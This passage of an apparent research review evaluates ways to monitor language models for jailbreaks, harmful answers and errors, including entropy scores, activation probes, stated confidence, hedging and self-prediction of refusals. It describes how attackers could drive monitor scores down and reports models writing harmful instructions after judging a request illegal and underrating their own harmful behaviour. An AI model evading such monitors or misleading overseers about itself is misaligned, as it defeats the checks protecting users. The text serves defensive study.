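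Neither recall rate would be good enough for a service in which one output in a thousand is harmful. If 1% of harmless outputs triggered an alarm, about 5% of alarms would be correct at 58% recall, and fewer than 1% at 9% recall.

### Ordinary answers are the harder comparison

Every false alarm in this comparison is a refusal, because the comparison leaves out ordinary helpful answers, which make up most of the traffic in a normal service. A monitor can recognise most refusals with a list of phrases, and Shen and colleagues use such a list as one way to check whether an attack has failed. Separating harmful answers from ordinary helpful ones is harder.

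This omission matters because harmful answers and refusals also differ in the type of writing. Refusals are short and formulaic, whereas two of the published examples of successful attacks are a film plot about money laundering and a passage of fiction in which a doctor recommends heroin. Even harmless fiction can continue in many ways, so some of the entropy gap may come from the type of writing rather than the harm.

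Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, include ordinary answers. Their system, SENTRY, generates only the first ten tokens of a reply. It searches them for refusal phrases, and then computes the score

score = Σᵢ wᵢ · (−log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token written and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. A token gets more weight if deleting it changes the meaning of its sentence more, which a small set of word vectors is enough to estimate. Rubenbauer and colleagues call the score an entropy, but it uses only the probability of the chosen token. The model always writes its most probable token, so a high score means that even its first choice was not very likely. A score of 0.16 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.85, and a score of 1.22 to one of 0.30.

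They tested eight models on 50 harmless requests, 50 plain harmful requests, and 50 harmful requests with a jailbreak. The table gives the average score over the middle half of each group. The number in brackets is the share of replies with no refusal phrase.

| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful | Harmful with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 (0%) | 0.42 (94%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 (0%) | 0.44 (100%) |
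| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 (6%) | 1.22 (100%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 (0%) | 0.74 (94%) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.12 | 0.14 (62%) | 0.59 (100%) |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 (94%) | 0.81 (100%) |
| Vicuna 13B v1.5 | 0.19 | 0.23 (86%) | 0.16 (96%) |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 (0%) | 0.09 (0%) |

On the Llama models and Mistral, replies to jailbreaks scored three to eight times as high as ordinary answers. This is much better evidence for a usable signal than a comparison with refusals. The gap disappeared on Vicuna, which has had little safety training and answered most harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Rubenbauer and colleagues expected this, since they attribute the signal to safety training. Falcon refused every jailbreak, so its results provide no evidence about harmful answers.

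The scores for plain harmful requests fit the argument less well. Mistral apparently answered 62% of these requests, yet its average score on them was 0.14, almost the same as for harmless requests. The 75th percentiles were also close, at 0.20 for plain harmful requests and 0.19 for harmless ones, so a monitor could hardly tell the two apart. The 62% may be too high, because Mistral has no standard refusal phrase and a keyword search could count some of its refusals as answers. Still, the result suggests that the score responds to the jailbreak rather than to the harm in the answer.

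The jailbreak prompts also had random colour names and numbers in brackets between the words, and told the model to adopt the persona of an evil villain. Either could make the first ten tokens of the reply harder to predict. None of the three groups contained harmless requests with the same additions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of complying with a harmful request from that of reading a strange prompt. On the DeepSeek model, the middle half of the jailbreak scores were all 0.81, probably because those replies began with the same ten tokens, in which case the average for this model reflects one stock opening.

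Rubenbauer and colleagues set the monitor's threshold at the 75th percentile of the scores for harmless requests. An operator therefore needs no examples of attacks to set it, but the monitor flags 25% of harmless requests by design. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B where about a third of the replies were harmful, the monitor caught 98% of the harmful replies, and 62% of its alarms were correct. In a service with 1,000 harmful outputs in a million, the same threshold would produce about 250,000 false alarms.

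A higher threshold would work better on this model, since three quarters of the jailbreak scores were at least 1.00 and three quarters of the harmless ones were at most 0.24. But setting a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate takes at least 99 harmless prompts, even under ideal conditions, and this test had only 50.

### When refusals are no longer standard, or no longer there

The argument's first step, that safe replies are stock phrases, is becoming less true. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as is safe instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. The training reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A stock refusal is safe but scores low on helpfulness, so the model earns a higher reward if it explains its reasons and offers alternatives.

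Yuan and colleagues give the example of a question about how to ignite a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. The earlier model o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, replied to an openly suspicious version with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." GPT-5, given a more neutral version, declined to give specifications but referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist. A reply like GPT-5's is mostly ordinary prose written for a particular request, so its mean entropy should be closer than a short refusal's to that of other helpful answers. This would narrow the entropy gap between safe and harmful replies. Yuan and colleagues measured safety and helpfulness but not entropy, so this is an inference.

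The same example shows a weakness in the third step. o3 answered the neutral version in full, and in its reasoning trace it described the question as a request for technical calculations. Nothing in the trace suggests that it came close to refusing. If the model doesn't recognise a request as harmful, the argument gives no reason to expect high entropy in the answer.

Safety training may also be missing altogether. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing, and a local operator may be running such a version without knowing it. The model would then have no trained refusal to compete with a harmful answer. The nearest evidence is the missing gap on Vicuna and the low scores for plain harmful requests on Mistral, which suggest that a model without safety training would write harmful answers as confidently as harmless ones. A direct test would measure entropy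 on the same harmful requests before and after removing the safety training.

### Detection from the first few tokens

A monitor that uses only the start of a reply can stop it before the user has read anything. It also avoids some of the problems of averaging over a long answer, because the first few words usually show whether the model will refuse. According to *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu et al., 2025), a model normally has one or two strong candidates for the first token of its reply to a harmless prompt. It has more when it replies to a jailbreak prompt, so the entropy of the first token is higher.

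Their method, SPD, uses more of the distribution than its entropy:

1. At each of the first five positions in the reply, record the 50 highest token probabilities.
2. Take the negative logarithm of each, which gives 250 numbers.
3. Pass these to a support vector machine, a small classifier trained on successful attacks and harmless prompts.

Candogan and colleagues used 25 positions instead of five for hosted models that return only the top five probabilities at each position. The last column of the table applies their results to a service where one output in a thousand is harmful.

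| Model | Probabilities used | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | top 50, 5 tokens | 99.8% | 0.04% | 71% |
| Vicuna 13B | top 50, 5 tokens | 93.7% | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | top 5, 25 tokens | 87.2% | 10.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4 | top 5, 25 tokens | 85.0% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | top 5, 25 tokens | 91.2% | 13.3% | 0.7% |

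The result on Llama 2 is the best in this section, and the method needs no second language model. But the false alarm rate is based on only one false alarm among 2,400 harmless prompts, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. If it were 0.2%, only a third of the alarms would be right. On the other four models, more than 99% of alarms would be false.

Vicuna is again much harder to monitor than a Llama model, as the argument from safety training predicts. Part of the difference may come from the attacks, because Llama 2 was tested on two types and Vicuna on two more. In one of the added types, a language model rewrites the request, and in the other, fluent text tries to persuade the model. SPD caught 79% of the rewritten requests and 84% of the persuasion attacks, compared with 99% of attacks that append an optimised string of characters. The persuasion result is encouraging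 because the training set had only five examples of that attack, but the test set had only 25.

Otherwise, the tests of SPD mostly used the types of attack it had trained on. The harmless prompts came from a set of everyday instructions and a set of simple language tasks, neither chosen to resemble an attack. A classifier with 250 inputs can learn how replies to particular attacks tend to begin, which would help less against a new type of attack.

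Attackers can also work against the signal directly. Many automated attacks choose a harmful opening, such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb", and search for a prompt that minimises

−Σᵢ log pᵢ

over the tokens of that opening. This is the unweighted form of the sum in SENTRY. An attacker who succeeds completely makes the model nearly certain of its first words, and the score falls towards zero. Candogan and colleagues still found high entropy under attack, perhaps because an attacker can stop as soon as the model complies, long before the opening becomes certain. Someone who knew about the monitor could keep going. Rubenbauer and colleagues warn of such evasion and did not test against it.

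Measuring the perplexity of the prompt itself takes less compute, but fluent jailbreaks pass this check easily. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) recorded no detections in 3,000 tests with fluent jailbreaks.

### Entropy trends inside the network

If the final token probabilities are an unreliable signal, the model's earlier layers might provide a better one. A language model processes text in a series of layers and normally converts only the last layer's activations into token probabilities. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's activations. This produces a provisional distribution over the next token, and a monitor can calculate its entropy as usual.

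Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, do this for every token of the prompt, before the model writes a reply, then check whether entropy tends to rise or fall across the prompt. Their most successful measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in a chosen direction. If the entropies were 3.0, 2.6, 2.8, 2.1 and 1.9, entropy would fall in three of the four steps, so downward monotonicity would be 0.75. The direction has to be found separately for each model, because harmful prompts went with falling entropy on Llama and Qwen but with rising entropy on Gemma.

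The main tests compared three sets of harmful prompts with two sets of harmless ones. About two thirds of the way through the network, monotonicity had a mean AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.759 on Gemma-7b. At the last layer tested, it fell to 0.865 on Llama but only to 0.929 on Qwen, so the advantage of the middle layers varies by model.

Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced the harmless prompts with hard negatives, which are harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste or a request for a fictional biography of someone who commits identity theft. The mean AUROC fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma. All three are below 0.5, so the measure usually ranked the harmless prompt as more suspicious than the harmful one. In the worst combination, on Llama, it did so in 91% of pairs. Reversing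 the score would make it fail on the everyday prompts instead.

Some of the hard negatives are debatable. One asks for an email that prompts a user for login credentials, which many people would call phishing. A few doubtful labels could pull an AUROC down towards 0.5, but they can't easily explain a reversal this large. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the measure responds to how a prompt is composed, not to whether its meaning is harmful.

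Two other results support this. First, the Llama and Gemma models were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, so a conflict with safety training can't explain the signal in them. Second, Llama's first layer gave almost as good a result in the main tests. The highest entropy at any token in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.930 there, although a model has processed very little of the prompt's meaning at that stage. A long prompt has more tokens at which an extreme value can occur, so both measures may partly reflect length. Nikolenko and colleagues leave comparisons with length and topic to future work.

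Even a reliable version would measure something different from the other monitors in this section, because it classifies prompts. The study did not check whether any of the prompts led to a harmful output. If a model refuses a harmful prompt, a correct alarm about the prompt would be a false alarm about the output.

### Why semantic entropy misses jailbreaks

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports a test that AI agents largely designed, ran and wrote up. It examined whether semantic entropy across several sampled replies can detect harmful prompts. The reasoning was that if a jailbreak only partly overcomes the safety training, some replies should refuse and others comply, so semantic entropy would be high. On Llama and Qwen models and two sets of harmful prompts, semantic entropy missed 85% to 98% of the prompts, and simpler measures of how much the replies varied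 did better.

Consistent refusals accounted for 73% to 97% of the misses. The models often gave nearly the same refusal every time, so all the samples fell into one group and the semantic entropy was close to zero. Stronger safety training makes refusals more consistent, which makes this kind of failure more likely.

In most of these cases, however, the model refused a harmful prompt, so a monitor of outputs did not fail, because there was no harmful output to detect. Attacks that always work are a more serious problem. If three of five samples refuse and two comply, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4) = 0.67 nats. If all five comply in the same way, it is 0, the same as when all five refuse. A search for refusal phrases could separate these two cases, but not five harmful answers from five consistent answers to a harmless question.

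The exact miss rates may not apply to other versions of the method. The agents grouped replies by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) instead of checking whether each reply implied the other, and the results changed sharply with the settings. But even with a better grouping method, semantic entropy would still be zero for consistent answers, because that follows from its definition.

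*Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes* (Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) trains probes on the model's activations to avoid the computation that sampling requires. The probes estimate the likelihood of a jailbreak in a single pass, just before the model generates its first token.

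## Confidence the model states in words

A model can also express uncertainty in its text. An operator can ask it to state its confidence as a number, such as a percentage after each answer. A monitor can search for hedging words the model uses unprompted, such as "might" or "I think". An operator can also ask the model to predict its own behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request, and compare the prediction with what it does.

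Collecting a confidence number takes an extra line in the prompt and a short program to read the reply. Hedges take more work to collect. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, labelled them by hand, and the two raters agreed only moderately until they re-read the definitions and scored again. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a language model to extract hedges, but matching against a word list needs no second model. Testing a model's prediction about its own behaviour takes two runs, the second in a fresh conversation so that the prediction can't influence what the model does.

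### What makes a stated number useful

Stated confidence is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers. The Brier score is the average of (c − z)², where c is the confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

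A monitor mainly needs the model's stated confidence to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and AUROC measures this. If a model is right 70% of the time and always states 70%, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it instead stated 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one, it would be badly overconfident, but an operator could catch every error by setting the threshold at 97%.

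Without special training, models state their confidence using only a few high numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to maths problems from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and the numbers clustered near the top of the scale even for wrong answers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the confidence numbers from chat models without reasoning training were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models. Having so few distinct values limits the choice of threshold, because a monitor has to treat every answer marked "95%" the same way.

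Larger models have problems with calibration too. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random with matching confidence.

### Stated confidence at the first error

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Daniel Theron tested whether a model's stated confidence falls when it makes a mistake, early enough for a monitor to interrupt it. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters made 15,200 attempts at school and competition maths problems, eight per problem. After each step, the model gave its confidence in that step and its confidence that everything so far was correct.

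Theron kept the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for the first wrong step. It had the reference solution, and the percentages had been removed. It found errors in 2,017 attempts. In a separate check on 100 solutions with known errors, it picked exactly the right step in 85.

The table shows the models' confidence that everything so far was correct.

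| Model | Confidence at the first error | Average confidence in error-free solutions | Errors where confidence fell by 10 points or more | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 95.5% | 1.6% | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 99.3% | 8.7% | 0.561 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.500 |

Even Llama's occasional drops in confidence would make a poor alarm. A monitor that flagged every drop of at least 10 points would have 8.7% recall and would also flag 4.1% of comparable sound steps.

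The AUROC figures compare only steps at the same position in a solution. This matters because Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as off track, so later steps were more likely to be off track. The step number alone had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, well above that of any stated confidence.

The models also failed to account for how the chance of error accumulates across steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right given the steps before it, the whole solution has only a 60% chance of being right. But at the first error, the models' average confidence in the whole solution so far was within half a point of their confidence in the latest step.

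### Finding an error and repairing it

Theron then cut solutions off just after the first error, set both percentages to either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. The test used two prompts: the original, and a version that also told the model to re-examine earlier steps if its confidence was below 50%. Theron repeated the test after sound steps to measure the harm from a false alarm.

The table shows how many percentage points the share of correct final answers changed when the inserted confidence was 10% instead of 95%.

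| Model | After an error, original prompt | After an error, told to re-examine | After a sound step, original prompt | After a sound step, told to re-examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +6.3 | +15.0 | −3.5 | −5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +10.2 | +15.9 | −13.0 | −22.8 |
| Mistral-7B | +3.7 | +2.5 | −7.6 | −11.0 |
| Phi-4 | +22.5 | +35.0 | −18.1 | −9.1 |

With the original prompt, the low number raised the correction rate by 3.7 to 22.5 points, although it did not indicate what was wrong. The models could therefore correct some errors that their own stated confidence had not revealed.

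But the low confidence number made the models reconsider sound work almost as readily as errors. When told to re-examine, Llama went back over its reasoning in 92.3% of continuations after an error and 91.7% after a sound step. Its success rate from sound steps fell from 76.2% to 53.4%, so re-examining often replaced good reasoning with bad.

Theron concludes that detection is the bottleneck. But repair is also limited. Even when the inserted text stated outright that the step contained an error, no model reached the right answer in more than 43% of continuations.

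For a monitor that inserts doubt, the break-even precision is

loss on sound steps ÷ (gain on errors + loss on sound steps).

For Mistral this is 67% with the original prompt and 81% with the instruction to re-examine. False alarms also accumulate over a solution. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and the first error is at step six, it has a 23% chance of interrupting the solution before that step.

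None of the four models was trained for long reasoning, which teaches models to check and revise their work as they go, so the results may not apply to models that were. Theron also didn't compare stated confidence with the token probabilities at the same steps, or ask the models for their confidence in a separate prompt afterwards. The models may have had some internal sign of the error that their stated confidence didn't reflect.

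### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = z − (q − z)²,

where q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 at 90% and −0.01 at 10%. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

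A logarithmic penalty for miscalibration, for example, lacks this second property. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model could instead earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with their reward, RLCR. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training with the usual reward. AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50, and accuracy was about the same. In a separate run on maths, ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26. The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar kinds of questions, where ECE was 0.21 for the model trained on HotpotQA and 0.25 for the one trained on maths.

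Before this training, the base model's AUROC was only 0.54 on HotpotQA and 0.56 on maths. The weak results in Theron's experiment are therefore probably not just due to the choice of problems that the models solved only some of the time.

Damani and colleagues also trained a second model of the same size to predict whether answers were right. On maths, this judge had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for stated confidence after RLCR. On unfamiliar questions, stated confidence did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.60, while neither of two versions of the judge scored above 0.57.

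Wang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning adjusts only the confidence values a model produces, so a model that nearly always states 95% rarely learns that 30% would have earned a higher reward. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two maths sets, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidence values first. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the question's success rate and 1 if that answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.70 and the wrong ones 0.20. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target value. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

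| Training | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR only | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

All the training was on maths. On other subjects, fine-tuning alone nearly halved the calibration error, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. The model became less overconfident but worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Even the full method raised AUROC there only to 0.713, so an operator would need training questions similar to those the model will face. A program must also be able to check the answers, and few organisations have such questions for their own work.

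### Hedging words

Hedges in short answers are a weak sign of error. Sadi and colleagues asked five open models 142 factual questions, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which would be the recall and false alarm rate of a monitor that flagged every hedge. Hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56.

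Sadi and colleagues also removed a key detail from each question. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise mostly guessed. They hedged in 27.3% of the wrong guesses, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to the complete questions. This difference could be due to chance.

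Hedges are more informative in long reasoning traces. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, count hedges such as "maybe" and signs of checking such as "let me check", then compute

hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges ÷ (checks + 1).

A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2. Models hedge in different ways, so the method builds a separate phrase list for each model. It starts with words that several language models associate with doubt or checking, then adds phrases with similar meanings from 90 of the monitored model's traces. Building the list requires a small embedding model but no marked answers. After that, the monitor only has to search the text for the listed phrases.

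The tests covered seven reasoning models and 5,455 answers to multiple-choice questions. About a quarter of the traces contained no hedges, and 96.1% of those led to a right answer, compared with roughly 80% of all traces. A monitor that flagged every trace with a hedge would catch about 95% of the errors but also flag about 70% of the right answers. A monitor can therefore reasonably let answers without hedges through, but it should have more evidence than a hedge before raising an alarm.

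The ratio had an average AUROC of 0.751, and stated confidence 0.745. Combining them gave 0.790, compared with 0.741 for semantic entropy from ten samples. But combining stated confidence with trace length gave 0.775, which was not significantly worse than the first combination. Some of the signal may therefore come from length, since a long trace has more room for hedges.

The results also depend on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces, which the provider had summarised, contained no hedges 53.3% of the time, compared with 4.3% for Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for many phones. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced seven traces without hedges, and three of their answers were marked wrong.

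Pandey and colleagues re-examined all 54 hedge-free traces that ended in an answer marked wrong, and attributed 46 of them to grading faults or ambiguous questions. They accepted the other eight as real errors, which they said put the error rate at 0.58%. However, they did not re-examine the answers marked right, where similar faults could hide errors, so 96.1% is the safer estimate of accuracy. Average stated confidence in the eight errors was 97.8%, so adding a check on stated confidence would not have helped catch them.

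*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) also found that tentative words, such as "might" and "could", were more common in incorrect reasoning when models labelled classroom conversations. But hedging is partly a matter of style, so a prompt that asks for a confident tone could remove the hedges without improving the answers. Pandey and colleagues did not test this.

### Predicting a refusal

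The cues so far concern wrong answers rather than harmful outputs. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four frontier models whether they would refuse a request and how confident they were, then gave them the request in a fresh conversation. The 300 requests, each in three wordings, covered subjects such as weapons, drugs and fraud and ranged from safe to clearly harmful.

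Gondil scored the predictions by sensitivity, written d′. It compares how often a model predicts refusal when it does refuse (the hit rate) with how often it predicts refusal when it goes on to answer (the false alarm rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. Guessing gives 0. A hit rate of 95% with 5% false alarms gives 3.3, and 60% with 40% gives 0.5.

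Overall sensitivity was high, ranging from 2.4 for GPT-5.2 to 3.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. Sensitivity fell by 40% to 75% near the boundary, where a model refused some wordings of a request and answered others. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 1.78 on clearly safe requests to 0.51 on requests the model usually, but not always, answered.

With three wordings, a mixed result normally means one or two refusals, so always predicting the more common outcome for each request would be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 was right 66% to 69% of the time on these requests, and Llama 3.1 405B was right 56% to 67% of the time. The two Claude models did better, at 75% to 79%.

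A monitor is most needed at the boundary, where a model refuses a dangerous request in one wording but answers it in another, because a user can get the harmful answer by rephrasing. If a model always refuses a request, there is no harmful output to catch, and a plainly harmless request is unlikely to produce one.

For some models, stated confidence helps show which of their predictions about whether they will refuse are reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence 85% of the time, and 98.3% of those predictions were right. An operator could send the requests with lower confidence to a person. This would work badly for GPT-5.2, which gave its highest confidence to 80% of its wrong predictions. Even perfect predictions of refusal would not detect harm, since a model with no safety training could correctly predict that it will answer everything.

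The models may also be drawing on general knowledge of what AI systems refuse. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this for other behaviours, including giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. They asked models to estimate how often they would show each behaviour in different situations, then correlated the estimates with the measured rates.

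The average correlation was 0.04 when the models were given only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions. It was 0.28 when they were given the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general" rather than themselves. Gondil's study didn't include this kind of comparison, so it doesn't show that a model predicts its own refusals better than another model could.

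The findings weaken the case for using self-prediction to monitor agents. When the models saw only a description, their estimates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models did not predict their own behaviour measurably more accurately than smaller models did.

Models can also fail to predict how a change to their prompt will affect their answer. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading statement to a simple maths problem. The statement changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials with GPT-5.5 and in all ten with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models answered no when asked whether the altered prompt would change their answer.

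## Predicting unsafe answers from the reasoning trace with small local tools

Models often fail to predict their own refusals in the cases where a monitor needs the prediction. A separate tool could instead use the prompt and the reasoning written so far to predict whether the final answer will be safe or unsafe. If the prediction is reliable and early enough, a local system can stop the model before it writes an unsafe answer.

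*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) compares how well people, language models and small classifiers predict unsafe answers from the reasoning trace. Every test prompt was a harmful request, so a safe answer meant a refusal.

### When the trace and the answer disagree

A reasoning trace can contain signs of refusal and still lead to a harmful answer. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, the reasoning model s1.1 describes a harmful request as illegal in its trace, writes that it should not respond, and then gives harmful instructions anyway. A monitor that took the word "illegal" as a sign of refusal would let this answer through. Treating the word as a sign of danger would wrongly flag refusals, because it is just as natural in a trace that ends in one. Some of the people who tried to predict the safety of answers from traces relied on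 such keywords and found no consistent link with the outcome.

A harmful trace can also come before a safe answer, which Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) call a "leak" in *Chain of Risk*. When they asked the open model GLM-Z1-9B how to cook poison into someone's food, its trace covered dosage, masking the taste and avoiding detection before the model refused. In all 15 models they tested, each on about 41,000 prompts, traces were on average slightly more harmful than answers.

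A monitor that treats a harmful trace as proof of a harmful answer would raise many false alarms, because some harmful traces end in safe answers. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, tested on 81,970 prompts, had safety scores of 92.60% for its traces and 98.19% for its answers. If these are shares of safe outputs, 7.40% of traces and 1.81% of answers were unsafe. Even if every unsafe answer followed an unsafe trace, about three quarters of the monitor's alarms would be false.

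A leak in the trace can still do damage if users see the trace or a log stores it. An operator who exposes traces therefore has to check the traces themselves, as well as using them to predict whether the answer will be unsafe.

### Counting words

The cheapest tool is a classifier based on word frequencies, known as TF-IDF. It turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word in its vocabulary. In the simplest version, the number for a word is

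count in this text × log(number of texts ÷ number of texts containing the word).

Suppose there are 1,000 training traces. A word that appears in all of them gets 0, however often it occurs in the current trace. If "illegal" appears in 100 training traces and twice in the current one, it gets 2 × ln 10 ≈ 4.6. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word and converts the weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the answer will be unsafe. This takes almost no computation and needs only the text of the trace.

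The units need not be whole words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared single words, pairs of words, sequences of three to five characters, and the length of the text alone. Character sequences worked best for recognising unsafe prompts.

Word counts lose most of the information in word order. "This is illegal, so I will refuse" and "I will not refuse, so this is illegal" have nearly the same counts. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) adds that classifiers based on word counts miss sarcasm and which words a negation applies to. These classifiers also need a fair number of labelled examples. In that study, AUROC for toxic text was 0.904 with about 5,000 examples and 0.836 with 500.

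Even so, word counts are a useful baseline for more complicated tools. If a probe on the model's activations does no better, it may only be detecting the subject of the prompt. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to act or abstain, found that probes beat word counts only modestly before the model reasoned, but by a wide margin afterward. The word counts came from the prompt, so the result shows that reasoning adds information about the decision, but that information may also be in the text of the trace.

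### Fine-tuned text classifiers

A small language model uses word order, so it can learn that "illegal, but" and "illegal, so" tend to lead to different answers. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-large, which has about 400 million parameters, on traces labelled by whether the resulting answer was safe. A model of this size can run on a laptop.

They also tried classifiers trained to recognise harmful answers, which come with public safety tests. They ran these on the whole trace, or on each paragraph separately, and predicted an unsafe answer if the classifier labelled the trace harmful. This method needs no new training, but leaks will cause wrong predictions.

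### Linear probes

A linear probe uses the model's activations instead of its words. Chan and colleagues built theirs in three steps:

1. At the last token of each sentence in the trace, save the activations from the model's final layer. For a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5, that is a list of 3,584 numbers.
2. Compress the list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training activations vary most.
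3. Pass the 50 numbers, z₁ to z₅₀, to a logistic regression, which computes

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ))).

The compression step needs no labels, so the labelled examples only have to determine 51 values (the 50 weights and b), and a small training set can be enough. Compressing one sentence's activations takes about 180,000 multiplications, while the model needs roughly 7 billion to generate one token. However, a probe works only with the model it was trained on.

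### The comparison by Chan, Yong and Bach

The study covered five open models. Three were versions of s1.1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained the other two, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the output of its larger R1 model. All five were existing models trained further on reasoning examples, mostly in mathematics and science. The s1.1 models started as chat models, and such training tends to weaken a chat model's refusals. On StrongReject, one of the study's three sets of harmful prompts, s1.1-7B gave unsafe answers about 73% of the time.

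Chan and colleagues used prompts from StrongReject (313 prompts), SORRY-Bench (450) and HarmBench (200). Each set's automatic evaluator labelled the answers safe or unsafe. To get more examples, they cut each trace after every sentence and had the model answer from that point. This produced 10,263 labelled examples for s1.1-7B on StrongReject, though examples from the same prompt are very similar. They tested the probes on prompts not in the training set.

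Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

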